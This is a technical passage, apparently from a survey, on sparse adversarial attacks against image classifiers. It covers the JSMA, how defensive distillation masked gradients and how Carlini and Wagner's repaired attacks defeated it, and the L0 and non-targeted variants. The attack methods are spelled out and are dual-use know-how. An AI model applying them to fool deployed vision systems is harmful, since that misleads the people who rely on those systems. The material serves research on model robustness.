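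Adversarial training on the images an attack produces reduces that attack's gain. Under the linear approximation, training against the sign rule has to shrink $\sum_i |g_i|$, but a small total can still be concentrated in a few pixels. In the extreme case, the whole total comes from $k$ pixels that can each change by the full pixel range, and a sparse attack on those pixels gains $1/\epsilon$ times as much as the sign rule. This ratio is about 32 at $\epsilon = 8/255$, a common limit for CIFAR-10.

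A linear model predicts that training against sparse attacks helps more against sign attacks than the other way round. The average $|g_i|$ over all pixels can't exceed the average over the $k$ largest, so if each chosen pixel can change by its full range, the sign rule gains at most $\epsilon n / k$ times as much as the sparse attack. For the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, a budget of 20 pixels and the same $\epsilon$, this factor is 1.6. However, training also changes a network's curvature, which a linear model leaves out.

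*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) found that adversarial training with L-infinity changes doesn't help against attacks that limit how many pixels change. On MNIST, the networks trained on L2 or L0 changes resisted these attacks best. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) reports that adversarial training alone failed against sparse attacks on MNIST and CIFAR images.

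*Sparse-PGD* gives the most detailed comparison. It attacks CIFAR-10 networks with a combination of gradient-based and black-box attacks that may change 20 pixels. Networks trained against L-infinity changes kept only 5% to 7% robust accuracy. The others did as follows:

| Training | Networks | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| L2 changes up to 0.5 | 4 | 89.8–95.2% | 4.9–14.1% |
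| L1 changes up to 12 | 2 | 76.2–80.7% | 16.8–16.9% |
| Sparse changes from an older attack, PGD₀ | 2 | 77.5–90.0% | 2.4–4.5% |
| Sparse changes from Sparse-PGD | 2 | 84.5–89.8% | 36.2–61.7% |

The networks also differ in design and training data, so small gaps between rows may be unrelated to the type of change. The advantage of L1 training over the other dense kinds is plausible, though, because L1 attacks tend to change fewer pixels. The advantage is limited because an L1 limit of 12 allows at most 12 colour values, or four whole pixels, to move over their full range, while changing 20 whole pixels can produce an L1 change of up to 60.

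Training on sparse changes doesn't protect a network against stronger attacks if the attack used in training is weak. The networks trained with PGD₀ kept 56% to 61% accuracy against PGD₀, but less than 5% against the full combination of attacks. Training on sparse changes also protects less well when the changed pixels form a block. The best network in the table fell to 26.7% accuracy against a single 5 by 5 patch, while a network trained on such patches kept 55.9%.

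Even within one norm, protection can drop sharply when changes are slightly larger than those used in training. Xu and colleagues attacked an MNIST network trained against L-infinity changes of up to 0.3, and its accuracy was 14.84% when they allowed changes of up to 0.4.

Duhme and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is especially effective against sparse attacks, because attacks with $p$ near 1 had to change more of the image after training. But their training included relatively sparse changes, with $p$ drawn from the whole range between 1 and 2. The result therefore doesn't show that L-infinity training protects against sparse attacks. Also, none of their attacks limited the number of pixels it could change.

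Training a network to resist sparse attacks with little computation is also harder. According to *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025), one-step training on sparse changes is prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network resists the weak attack used in training but not stronger ones. Softer training labels and an objective that balances clean and adversarial accuracy made the loss change more smoothly with the input, which greatly narrowed the gap with multi-step training.

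### Training against several norms at once

Another approach is to train against several kinds of change together. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) starts with a network that already resists attacks under one norm and retrains it briefly, usually for three passes through the data, to resist attacks under others. Researchers often score such networks by union accuracy, the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under every attack tested. *S2O* (2026), which adds a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights, points out that union accuracy can't exceed the accuracy under the worst single norm.

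*Generalist++* (2025) instead reports union robustness as the average of a network's accuracies under L-infinity and L2 attacks. A network with 50% accuracy under one and 70% under the other would score 60% by that definition, but at most 50% if only inputs that withstand both attacks counted.

Testing with a single norm can therefore miss a weakness. *Auto-ART* (2026) retested ten networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers. On average, the networks' mean robust accuracy over several norms was 12.3 percentage points lower than their robust accuracy under L-infinity attacks alone, and their robust accuracy under the worst norm was 23.5 points lower. L1 attacks did the most damage to the networks trained against L-infinity changes that the paper profiles in detail.

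Progress on union accuracy has been modest. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several specialised networks and chooses among them for each image. On CIFAR-100, it raises union accuracy over L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks to 18.23%, from 15.86% for the better of two earlier methods. On the 100-class subset of ImageNet, it reaches 39.65%, up from 37.52%. None of these attacks limits the number of pixels changed, so the scores don't measure protection against the kind of change the JSMA makes.

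## Defensive distillation and the choice between logits and probabilities

Adversarial training requires the defender to generate attacked images throughout training. In November 2015, the month they published the JSMA, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed a defence that needs no such images. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* describes a way to train a network so that its gradients are far smaller, and tests it only against the JSMA. The attack's success rate on MNIST fell below 1%. In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner raised it back to 96% with small changes to the attack, showing that the network was about as easy to fool as before.

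### Training at a high temperature

Distillation began as a way to compress a large network into a smaller one. The small network learns from the large one's class probabilities, called soft labels, instead of the correct class alone. If the large network assigns an image of a badly written 7 probabilities of 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1, those probabilities also give the small network information about how the two digits can look alike.

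A trained network's probabilities are often so close to 0 and 1 that they contain little of this information. Distillation therefore divides the logits by a constant $T$, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j/T}}$$

With $T = 1$ this is the ordinary softmax. Two classes with logits of 4 and 0 then get probabilities of 98% and 2%, but at $T = 20$ they get 55% and 45%.

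Defensive distillation uses two networks of the same size, since its purpose is not compression:

1. Train a network on the correct classes with the softmax at temperature $T$.
2. Run it on every training image, still at temperature $T$, and save the probabilities as soft labels.
3. Train a second network with the same architecture on the soft labels at temperature $T$.
4. Set the temperature to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

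Papernot and colleagues argue that ordinary labels force a network to be overconfident about ambiguous images, and that soft labels should produce a function that changes more gradually around the training images. They acknowledge that perfect training would make the second network a copy of the first, because the cross-entropy is lowest when the second network reproduces the soft labels exactly. Any benefit from the soft labels would therefore have to come from imperfect training.

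### The claim of smoother networks

Their other argument uses the Jacobian. At temperature $T$, the derivative of the probability of class $j$ with respect to pixel $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_T = \frac{1}{T}\,\frac{e^{Z_j/T}}{g^2}\sum_l \left(\frac{\partial Z_j}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial Z_l}{\partial x_i}\right)e^{Z_l/T}, \qquad g = \sum_l e^{Z_l/T}$$

Papernot and colleagues conclude that a higher temperature shrinks every entry of the Jacobian if the logits stay fixed, because of the factor $1/T$ and the division by $T$ inside the exponentials. They expect the trained weights to preserve this lower sensitivity when the temperature returns to 1, but say this needs further formal analysis.

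The conclusion doesn't hold even for fixed logits. With two classes, the formula reduces to $F_1F_2/T$ times the difference between the logits' derivatives. If one logit leads by 20, $F_1F_2/T$ is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ at $T = 1$ and 0.01 at $T = 10$, so the higher temperature makes the derivative about five million times larger. The softmax is almost flat when one input is far ahead of the other, and dividing the logits by a higher temperature narrows that gap, which moves them to a steeper part of the function.

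Training at temperature $T$ also makes the logits about $T$ times larger, because the softmax divides them by $T$ and the network must still learn to give the correct class a high probability. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at $T = 100$.

Suppose distillation did nothing except multiply every logit by $T$. At temperature 1, the factor $1/T$ in the formula would then become a factor of $T$. At the boundary between two classes, where they are tied, the probabilities would change $T$ times as fast as on the ordinary network. Almost everywhere else, one class would be well ahead and the probabilities would hardly change at all. The boundaries would not move, because multiplying every logit by $T$ doesn't change which is largest, so every adversarial example for the ordinary network would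 still work.

### The tests with the JSMA

Papernot and colleagues trained nine-layer networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Without distillation, these classified 99.51% and 80.95% of test images correctly, and distillation changed the accuracy by less than 1.4 percentage points. For each network, they tried to turn each of 100 test images into each of the nine other classes, making 900 attempts. The attack could change at most 112 features, the limit from the original MNIST experiments. That is 14.3% of the pixels in an MNIST image but 3.6% of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 photograph.

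| Success rate on | No distillation | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 20 | T = 50 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.89% | 91% | 82.23% | 24.67% | 6.78% | 1.34% | 1.45% | 0.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.89% | 92.78% | 87.67% | 67% | 47.56% | 18.23% | 6.23% | 5.11% |

At $T = 100$, only four of the 900 attempts on MNIST succeeded. The paper gives 92.78% as the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 when it introduces the limit, before it mentions a defence, but the table lists that number under distillation at temperature 1. Either way, the attack reached its target about nine times in ten on an undefended network. Distillation at temperature 1 gave little or no protection, which suggests that soft labels alone don't help.

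Distillation made the gradients much smaller. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, their average size was above 0.001 for 4,763 of the 10,000 test images and below $10^{-40}$ for eight. After distillation at $T = 100$, it was above 0.001 for 172 images and below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908. Papernot and colleagues describe this as a reduction by a factor of up to $10^{30}$ and take it as evidence of a smoother network. But their software used 32-bit numbers, which lose precision below about $10^{-38}$ and become zero below about $10^{-45}$, so the program had effectively no gradient left for most images.

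The defensive distillation paper estimated robustness as the average share of features the attack had to change to reach its easiest target. On MNIST, distillation raised this share from 1.55% to about 14%, almost exactly the attack's limit of 112 pixels. The 14% figure therefore seems to reflect mainly where the attack stopped, not how far away the nearest adversarial example was.

They also measured the CIFAR-10 network's confidence, counting it as zero whenever the network was wrong. The average rose from 71.85% at $T = 1$ to 81.06% at $T = 20$. Since accuracy at $T = 20$ was 81.39%, the network must have averaged more than 99% confidence in its correct answers, even though distillation was meant to discourage overconfidence.

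### Why the attack on probabilities failed

The JSMA's original code used logits, but Carlini and Wagner learned from its developers that the experiments on distilled networks had used probabilities. Every derivative of the target class's probability $F_t$ contains $F_t$ itself as a factor. If the target's logit trails the leading one by 5 on an ordinary network, $F_t$ is about 0.007. On a distilled network with logits a hundred times larger, the gap is 500 and $F_t$ is about $10^{-217}$, which a 32-bit program stores as zero. All the derivatives are then zero, so no pair of pixels meets the attack's criteria and the search ends without changing any pixels.

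Rounding also accounts for the gradual decline in the table. A 32-bit probability rounds to zero when the target's logit trails the largest by about 104. The saliency score multiplies two derivatives that each contain $F_t$, so it can round to zero at a gap of only about 50. A target that trails by 10 on an ordinary digit classifier would trail by 50 at $T = 5$, the temperature at which the attack's success rate on MNIST drops from 82% to 25%. CIFAR-10 networks are less confident, so their gradients round to zero at a higher temperature.

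The same problem stops the untargeted fast gradient sign method. Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, start from the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial Z_i} = F_i - y_i$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for the class used as the label in the loss and 0 for the rest. When the network assigns probability 1 to the correct class, $F_i$ equals $y_i$ for every class and the gradient vanishes. If the attacker uses a target class as the label instead, the derivative is −1 for the target and +1 for the predicted class. The input gradient is then the derivative of the gap between these two logits, which is what a targeted attacker wants to know.

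They tested this on a network they had distilled at $T = 30$ to distinguish two digits. Untargeted FGSM, its iterative version and the JSMA all failed, while the targeted versions of both FGSM attacks succeeded. With only two classes, moving an input out of one class is the same as moving it into the other, so the difference came entirely from how the attacks computed their gradients.

The JSMA is a targeted attack too, and Katzir and Elovici treat it as an exception. They say that one pixel in each pair serves to lower the correct class and the other to raise the target, and that the derivative for the correct class is the one that vanishes. The attack doesn't divide the work in this way, since it adds up both pixels' effects on all classes. A missing logarithm explains the failure better:

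$$\nabla_x \log F_t = \frac{\nabla_x F_t}{F_t}$$

The cross-entropy loss for a target is $-\log F_t$, and differentiating the logarithm cancels the factor $F_t$ that makes the JSMA's derivatives vanish. In exact arithmetic the ranking of the pixels stays the same, because they all share this factor. An attacker could therefore have made the JSMA work again by differentiating $\log F_t$ instead of $F_t$, without knowing the temperature. The program must compute the logarithm directly from the logits, because the gradient can't be recovered once $F_t$ has been rounded to zero.

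### Whether the attack on logits failed

Logits don't pass through the softmax, so their derivatives can't vanish in this way. Carlini and Wagner nevertheless report that the logit version of the attack fails on distilled networks. They attribute this to the attack weighting all classes equally, so it can reject a useful pixel because changing it also raises the logit of a class that has no chance of being predicted. They argue that distillation makes this problem worse by making the logits larger.

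Larger logits alone can't have that effect. If every logit is $T$ times larger, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are too, and they keep their signs. All the scores grow by the same factor $T^2$, so their ranking stays the same and the attack changes the same pixels with the same result. The equal weighting is a flaw, but it is also present when attacking an ordinary network. For distillation to make it worse, the second network would have to differ from the first in more than scale.

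Wiyatno and Xu did not find that the attack failed on distilled networks. They distilled networks at $T = 1$ and $T = 100$ and attacked them with no limit on the number of changes, using the easiest target class for each image. The table gives their results for attacks that brighten pixels. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

| Images | Attack uses | Success, T = 1 | Average changes | Success, T = 100 | Average changes |
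|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Probabilities | 100% | 17.9 | 0.1% | 2.6 |
| MNIST | Logits | 100% | 52.0 | 100% | 37.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Probabilities | 100% | 17.5 | 2.6% | 3.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Logits | 100% | 45.1 | 100% | 32.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Probabilities | 100% | 15.5 | 4.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Logits | 100% | 42.2 | 100% | 46.8 |

Attacks that used logits to choose which pixels to darken succeeded at least 95.6% of the time at $T = 100$. The few attacks that succeeded with probabilities needed only two to four changes. In these cases, the network had presumably barely classified the image correctly, so the target's probability had not rounded to zero.

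The two studies used different networks and targets of different difficulty, and Carlini and Wagner give no success rate for the logit version on distilled networks, so it isn't clear why they disagree. The scaling argument supports Wiyatno and Xu. If they are right, an attack with the original JSMA code would have exposed the weakness, and the defence looked strong because its evaluation used probabilities instead. A limit of 112 pixels would have stopped some of the attacks on harder targets, but hardly 99.5% of them.

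### The repaired attack

Carlini and Wagner made three changes to the JSMA. They first divided the distilled network's logits by the training temperature and differentiated the resulting probabilities:

$$\hat F(x) = \text{softmax}(Z(x)/T)$$

The attacker uses $\hat F$ only to choose pixels and still has to fool the real network, which runs at temperature 1. The two networks give every image the same top class, so a change that fools $\hat F$ also fools the real network. Dividing by $T$ returns the logits to their ordinary size, so the derivatives no longer round to zero. Using probabilities also gives very little weight to classes that are very unlikely, which deals with the flaw in the logit version.

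Next, they replaced the product $-\alpha\beta$ with the difference $\alpha - \beta$, which worked slightly better. Finally, they picked one pixel at a time instead of a pair. The new score makes this possible because it is additive. For pixels $p$ and $q$,

$$\alpha_{pq} - \beta_{pq} = (\alpha_p + \alpha_q) - (\beta_p + \beta_q) = (\alpha_p - \beta_p) + (\alpha_q - \beta_q)$$

With the additive score, a pair's score is the sum of its two pixels' scores, so the best pair is always the two best single pixels, and searching over pairs gains nothing whether the outputs are logits or probabilities. This isn't true of the product score, because expanding it gives the cross terms $-\alpha_p\beta_q$ and $-\alpha_q\beta_p$, which depend on both pixels. Picking single pixels also lets the attack update the derivatives after every change and stop as soon as one pixel is enough.

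Carlini and Wagner write the rule as

$$p^* = \arg\max_p \left(2\,\frac{\partial \hat F_t}{\partial x_p} - \sum_{j=0}^{9} \frac{\partial \hat F_j}{\partial x_p}\right)$$

The last sum is always zero for probabilities, so the repaired attack picks the pixel that raises the target's probability fastest. It needs only one row of the Jacobian and no saliency map.

The four-pixel classifier from the earlier example shows the effect of each version. Its logits were 2, 0.5 and 0, with the second class as the target. An idealised distilled copy at $T = 100$ has logits of 200, 50 and 0:

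| Attack on the distilled copy | What it computes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities at temperature 1 | Target probability of about $10^{-65}$, stored as 0 | Changes nothing |
| Logits | All scores 10,000 times larger, in the same order | Changes pixels 1 and 2 and succeeds |
| Repaired attack | Target derivatives of 0.63, 0.25, −0.20 and 0.05 | Changes pixel 1 and succeeds |

On MNIST, the repaired attack reached its target on 96.4% of attempts against a network distilled at $T = 100$, changing 36.4 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner caution that this comparison isn't entirely fair, since they had tuned the attack to distilled networks. The result removes the evidence that distillation makes a network harder to fool, though it doesn't show that distillation has the opposite effect. The attack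 also worked at every other temperature they tried between 1 and 100.

A month later, Carlini and Wagner attacked distilled networks with new methods that search for the smallest change. The method that minimizes the number of changed pixels succeeded every time on MNIST, changing 19 pixels on average to reach a random target class, compared with 16 on an ordinary network. As the distillation temperature rose from 1 to 100, the JSMA's success rate fell steeply, but adversarial examples did not get farther from the original images. The correlation between temperature and the L2 size of the change Carlini and Wagner's attack needed was −0.05.

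### How the authors replied

Papernot and his co-authors had written that defensive distillation would not start an arms race, because it was unclear how an attacker who knew about it could adapt. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) tested the defense again with a different attack, FGSM, but not with the repaired JSMA, which appeared the same month. With an $\epsilon$ of 0.3, FGSM fooled their undistilled MNIST network on 88.03% of attempts and the network distilled at $T = 100$ on fewer than 1.5%.

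FGSM was a poor independent check because it fails on distilled networks for the same reason as the JSMA. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, examined the images that FGSM produced from networks distilled at $T = 50$. On MNIST and on notMNIST, a collection of letters in many typefaces, most were identical to the originals because the gradient had rounded to zero. Against changes computed on another network, the distilled networks did no better than undefended ones and often did worse. Targeted sign attacks also worked, and their gradients were many orders of magnitude larger on the distilled networks than on the others.

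Carlini and Wagner say that distillation still resists FGSM after they divide the logits by $T$, and that they can't explain why. This remains puzzling because the division should remove the rounding problem, and Katzir and Elovici's targeted sign attack succeeded without any division.

In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), Papernot and McDaniel accepted that attackers could evade the original defence, and that it had destroyed the gradients that attackers use but had not reduced the network's errors. Their new version keeps the temperature at 1 throughout and changes the labels. It runs the first network 20 times on each training image, each time with a random selection of neurons switched off, and measures how much the logits vary. The second network has an extra class for outliers. Its labels split the probability between the correct class and the outlier class, giving the outlier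 class more when the first network's logits varied more. An added term in the loss targets the kind of small changes that optimisation attacks find.

The defence was tested on MNIST against three attacks, which were the JSMA, a gradient attack related to FGSM, and an optimisation attack based on Carlini and Wagner's. These fooled an undefended network on 92.2%, 90.8% and 96.0% of attempts, respectively. The defended network correctly classified or flagged as outliers a large share of the JSMA and gradient images whose perturbations had an L2 norm below 4, equivalent to changing 16 pixels from black to white. The optimisation attack could still evade it at some settings. Its accuracy on clean digits was 97.28%, compared with 98.41% without the defence.

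This version did about equally well against attacks computed on the network itself and attacks copied from another network, which is the better evidence for it. The original defence would have failed that test. But the evaluation covered only MNIST, and Papernot and McDaniel call it preliminary. The attacks also aimed only at the ten digits and did not otherwise adapt to the new outlier class.

Katzir and Elovici added a simpler argument against the theory behind the first version. They trained a single network at a high temperature on ordinary labels, then set the temperature to 1, and found the same accuracy and resistance to attack as with two rounds of training. Together with the failure of distillation at temperature 1, this result indicates that the resistance came from the large logits, with no visible contribution from the soft labels.

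They go further and argue that no defence can block targeted attacks without making a network untrainable, because training and targeted attacks both use the gradient of a loss for a class the network doesn't yet predict. This doesn't follow, because a network can have a useful gradient and still require a large change to the input to alter its prediction, which is what adversarial training aims for.

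### Testing a defence against a weak attack

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which Papernot co-wrote, introduced the term "gradient masking" for what distillation does. The gradients become useless to an attacker, but the adversarial examples remain. The paper shows that an attacker can find them without the defended network's gradients by running FGSM on an undistilled substitute network and trying the resulting images on the defended one. This worked on networks distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100, even though running FGSM directly on them failed.

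An attacker who can read a network's weights should do at least as well as one who can only imitate the network, so a substitute attack that beats the direct attack suggests masking. The same paper found this pattern in a network trained on FGSM images with an $\epsilon$ of 0.15. When the attacks used an $\epsilon$ of 0.3, the direct attack fooled the network 10.12% of the time and the substitute attack 38.54%. After training with an $\epsilon$ of 0.3, the rates were 0.91% and 1.31%.

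A substitute is less useful to an attacker who may change only a few pixels. JSMA images with 7.14% of their pixels changed fooled another network 14.70% of the time on average, and those with 28.57% changed did so 55.53% of the time. The JSMA normally stops once the substitute predicts the target, so for this test the researchers made it continue until it reached the pixel limit. Carlini and Wagner likewise got their images to transfer by requiring the target's logit to exceed the others by a wide margin. Nearly all the images transferred between two ordinary MNIST networks at a margin of 20, but a distilled network required a margin of 40.

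*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) extends the point to any defence that disrupts the search for adversarial examples without correcting the network's underlying mistakes. An attacker can find adversarial examples on another model and use them against the defended network.

The JSMA was a weak test of distillation because it is a greedy search that is not guaranteed to find the smallest change, so its failure is little evidence about whether a small change exists. Carlini and Wagner advise anyone who proposes a defence to find out why an attack fails on it and to look for an argument that no one can adapt the attack. In this case, printing the derivatives would have revealed the zeros. In their later paper, they recommend testing a defence both by attacking it directly with a strong method and by trying to transfer high-confidence adversarial examples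 from an undefended network.

Gradients can vanish even in undefended networks. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked normally trained networks that read marks on voting ballots. Some of them gave class probabilities of exactly 1 and 0, which made the gradients zero. Changing the loss function made the attack work again. Yu (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, traces such failures to underflow and rounding in the cross-entropy loss and derives the scaling factor for the logits that minimises the error. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, attacks that used this factor were stronger than attacks that used the standard losses, including the loss Carlini and Wagner designed to get past distillation.

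## Stronger and cheaper ways to pick pixels

The repaired JSMA that broke defensive distillation still picked pixels greedily and never undid a change. In August 2016, Carlini and Wagner published an attack that also limits the number of changed pixels, but it starts by allowing every pixel to change and gradually rules pixels out. It changed far fewer pixels than the JSMA but required more computation. In 2018 and 2020, two other groups kept the JSMA's greedy search and corrected how it scores pixels.

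### Removing pixels instead of adding them

Gradient descent can't reduce the L0 size directly. The L0 size jumps by 1 as soon as a pixel changes at all and is flat everywhere else, so it has no useful slope. Carlini and Wagner get around this by repeatedly running an attack on the L2 size, which is smooth. For a target class $t$, that attack solves

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\ 0\right)$$

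The function $f$ measures how far the target class's logit is below the largest other logit, and it reaches zero when the two are equal. The constant $c$ sets the weight on reaching the target relative to keeping the change small. To keep every pixel between 0 and 1, the attack writes each pixel's value as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh w + 1)$ and adjusts $w$ using Adam, a standard version of gradient descent.

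Carlini and Wagner chose this $f$ after trying seven candidates. The worst candidate, the cross-entropy loss used in earlier attacks, led to changes three times as large as the best did. Their choice also avoids two weaknesses of the JSMA. It uses logits, so its derivatives don't vanish when the network is very confident, and it compares the target class only with the highest-scoring other class, so lower-scoring classes have no influence.

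The L0 attack repeats four steps:

1. Run the L2 attack, but let it change only the allowed pixels. At first these are all the pixels in the image.
2. If it finds an adversarial example, compute the gradient $g$ of $f$ at the altered image.
3. Multiply each allowed pixel's gradient by its change $\delta_i$ to estimate how much the pixel contributes.
4. Freeze the pixel that contributes least at its original value, and start again.

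The attack ends when the L2 attack fails, and returns the last adversarial example it found. Step 3 uses the first-order prediction to estimate the effect of undoing a change. Restoring pixel $i$ to its original value changes $f$ by about $-g_i\delta_i$, so the best pixel to restore is the one with the smallest effect. The printed rule picks the smallest $g_i\delta_i$, which makes sense only if $g$ is the reduction in $f$ per unit of change. Carlini and Wagner explain it that way, although they define $g$ as the gradient, which has the opposite sign. When they instead froze the pixel with the smallest change, ignoring the gradient, the attack changed 1.5 times as many pixels.

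On the four-pixel classifier from the earlier examples, the target trails by 1.5, and the best L2 change moves each pixel in proportion to its derivative. The table shows how much of the gap each pixel closes:

| Round | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel to freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.004 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.19 | 0.11 | – | 3 |
| 3 | 1.29 | 0.21 | – | – | 2 |
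| 4 | 1.50 | – | – | – | 1 |

Once pixel 1 is also frozen, the attack has no pixels left to change, so it returns the result of round 4. It brightens pixel 1 by just over 0.3, whereas the JSMA brightened two pixels by 0.5 each.

Carlini and Wagner describe the JSMA as growing a set of changed pixels and their attack as shrinking one. The JSMA starts with an empty set and picks its first pixels from derivatives at an image that may be far from the target class. It then permanently sets those pixels to an extreme value. The shrinking attack has a working adversarial example from the first round onwards and judges each pixel by its contribution to that example. It can change the remaining pixels in either direction, by any amount, and it readjusts all of them after every removal.

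The attack is still greedy in one respect, because it never unfreezes a pixel. If two pixels can replace each other, it may freeze one early and later find that changing the other isn't enough on its own. The final set is therefore minimal only in the sense that the attack couldn't remove its next candidate, and a smaller set may exist elsewhere in the image.

Running the L2 attack repeatedly takes a lot of computation. If the attack froze one pixel at a time until only 16 pixels of an MNIST digit could still change, it would run the L2 attack about 770 times. Carlini and Wagner therefore start each run from the previous solution, which is usually close to the new one. They also begin with a very small $c$, such as $10^{-4}$, and double it until the L2 attack succeeds or $c$ passes a limit such as $10^{10}$.

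### The comparison on digits and small photographs

Carlini and Wagner compared the new attack with the JSMA on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10. They took the JSMA code from CleverHans and made it 50 times faster without affecting its results. Neither attack had a limit on the number of changes. The table gives the average number of changes for the easiest of the nine wrong classes, a random one and the hardest:

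| Attack | MNIST, easiest | MNIST, random | MNIST, hardest | CIFAR-10, easiest | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| JSMA on logits | 20 | 56 | 180 | 20 | 58 | 150 |
| JSMA on probabilities | 17 | 45 | 100 | 25 | 110 | 240 |

Every attack reached its target every time, except that the JSMA on logits failed on 2% of the hardest MNIST targets. The attacks differed mainly in how many changes they made. For a random target, the JSMA needed about three times as many changes as the new attack did on MNIST, and four to eight times as many on CIFAR-10. On the hardest MNIST targets, the JSMA on logits changed 23% of the image on average, more than the 14.5% that Papernot and colleagues had allowed.

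The CIFAR-10 figures for the easiest class are a little too low for all three attacks, because the network already misclassified 20% of the photographs and those needed no change.

In the table, neither logits nor probabilities are consistently better for the JSMA. Probabilities worked better on MNIST but worse on CIFAR-10, where they nearly doubled the number of changes for a random target. Wiyatno and Xu later found that probabilities worked better on CIFAR-10 for the easiest target. On MNIST, the two studies report similar numbers of changes with probabilities (17 and 17.9) but very different numbers with logits (20 and 52.0). Neither paper explains the logit discrepancy, and such differences are a reason to distrust any single figure for "the JSMA".

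Comparing attacks on colour images also requires a common unit. The JSMA counts every changed colour value, so its 58 changes on CIFAR-10 could lie in as few as 20 pixels or as many as 58. Carlini and Wagner normally count whole pixels, so changing all three values in a pixel counts the same as changing one. The JSMA's scores don't take this into account. To make the comparison fairer to the JSMA, they relaxed their rule and say they evaluated under both ways of counting, but their table prints only one set of numbers and doesn't specify the unit.

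### Why the JSMA scored zero on ImageNet

Carlini and Wagner tested their L0 attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that Inception v3, a large image classifier, classified correctly. The attack succeeded on all of them. On average, it changed 48 pixels when any wrong class would do, 410 for a random target class, and 5,200 for the class with the lowest predicted probability. These averages are 0.05%, 0.5% and 5.8% of the 89,401 pixels in a 299 by 299 image. For a random target, the attack changed a larger share of the pixels, 2%, on MNIST digits, which are smaller images and gave it fewer pixels to choose from.

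The same table lists both versions of the JSMA with a success rate of 0%. Carlini and Wagner didn't run the pair search, because the image has 268,203 colour values and each round would take about $2^{36}$ (69 billion) operations. A single table of pair scores in CleverHans would also fill 288 gigabytes of memory. When Carlini and Wagner scored single values instead of pairs, they found that the success rate fell "dramatically". They give no figures for this test and list the JSMA as always failing.

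The 0% success rate therefore reflects how much computation the search needs. It doesn't show that an ImageNet classifier's derivatives point to the wrong pixels. A month earlier, Carlini and Wagner had themselves found that single pixels worked as well as pairs on MNIST. The two findings are consistent if the ImageNet experiment used logits. Very few single pixels pass the JSMA's two tests on logits, and with 1,000 classes the second test adds up 999 derivatives, nearly all for classes that don't affect the result. The MNIST repair used probabilities, for which the best pair is always the two best single pixels.

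The probability version therefore didn't need the pair search on ImageNet either. It only has to find the largest of 268,203 derivatives, which is far less work than the backward pass that computes them. Changing a few thousand colour values would take a few thousand backward passes, which is slow but feasible. The 0% result doesn't show whether this version would have reached its targets with a reasonable number of changes.

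### Dropping the target and the fixed direction

Many attackers only want the network to be wrong. With the original JSMA, they would have to run the attack once for each wrong class and keep the best result. Wiyatno and Xu proposed a non-targeted version that runs once. It applies the same kind of map to the correct class $y$ with the signs reversed, so it looks for pixels that lower $y$ and raise the others:

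$$\alpha_{pq} = \sum_{i \in \{p,q\}} \frac{\partial Z_y}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \beta_{pq} = \sum_{i \in \{p,q\}} \sum_{j \neq y} \frac{\partial Z_j}{\partial x_i}$$

$$(p^*, q^*) = \arg\max_{(p,q)} \left(-\alpha_{pq}\,\beta_{pq}\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha_{pq} < 0 \ \text{ and } \ \beta_{pq} > 0$$

This is the rule for brightening pixels. To darken them, the attack requires $\alpha > 0$ and $\beta < 0$. The attack stops as soon as the network predicts anything other than $y$. Another version uses probabilities instead of logits. Its score is again $\alpha^2$, and it picks the two pixels that lower the correct class's probability fastest.

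Their maximal JSMA also removes the need to choose between brightening and darkening in advance. In each round, it computes $-\alpha\beta$ for every pair and every class $c$, including the correct one, and picks the pair and class with the highest score. It then changes the pair to raise the output for $c$ if $c$ is a wrong class, or to lower it if $c$ is the correct class. The sign of $\alpha$ determines whether that means brightening or darkening. On MNIST, the attack computes about three million scores per round instead of 307,000. Unlike the targeted attack, it also uses every row of the Jacobian separately. Because it could brighten a pixel in one round and darken it in the next, it records past changes and drops any pixel that it is about to reverse.

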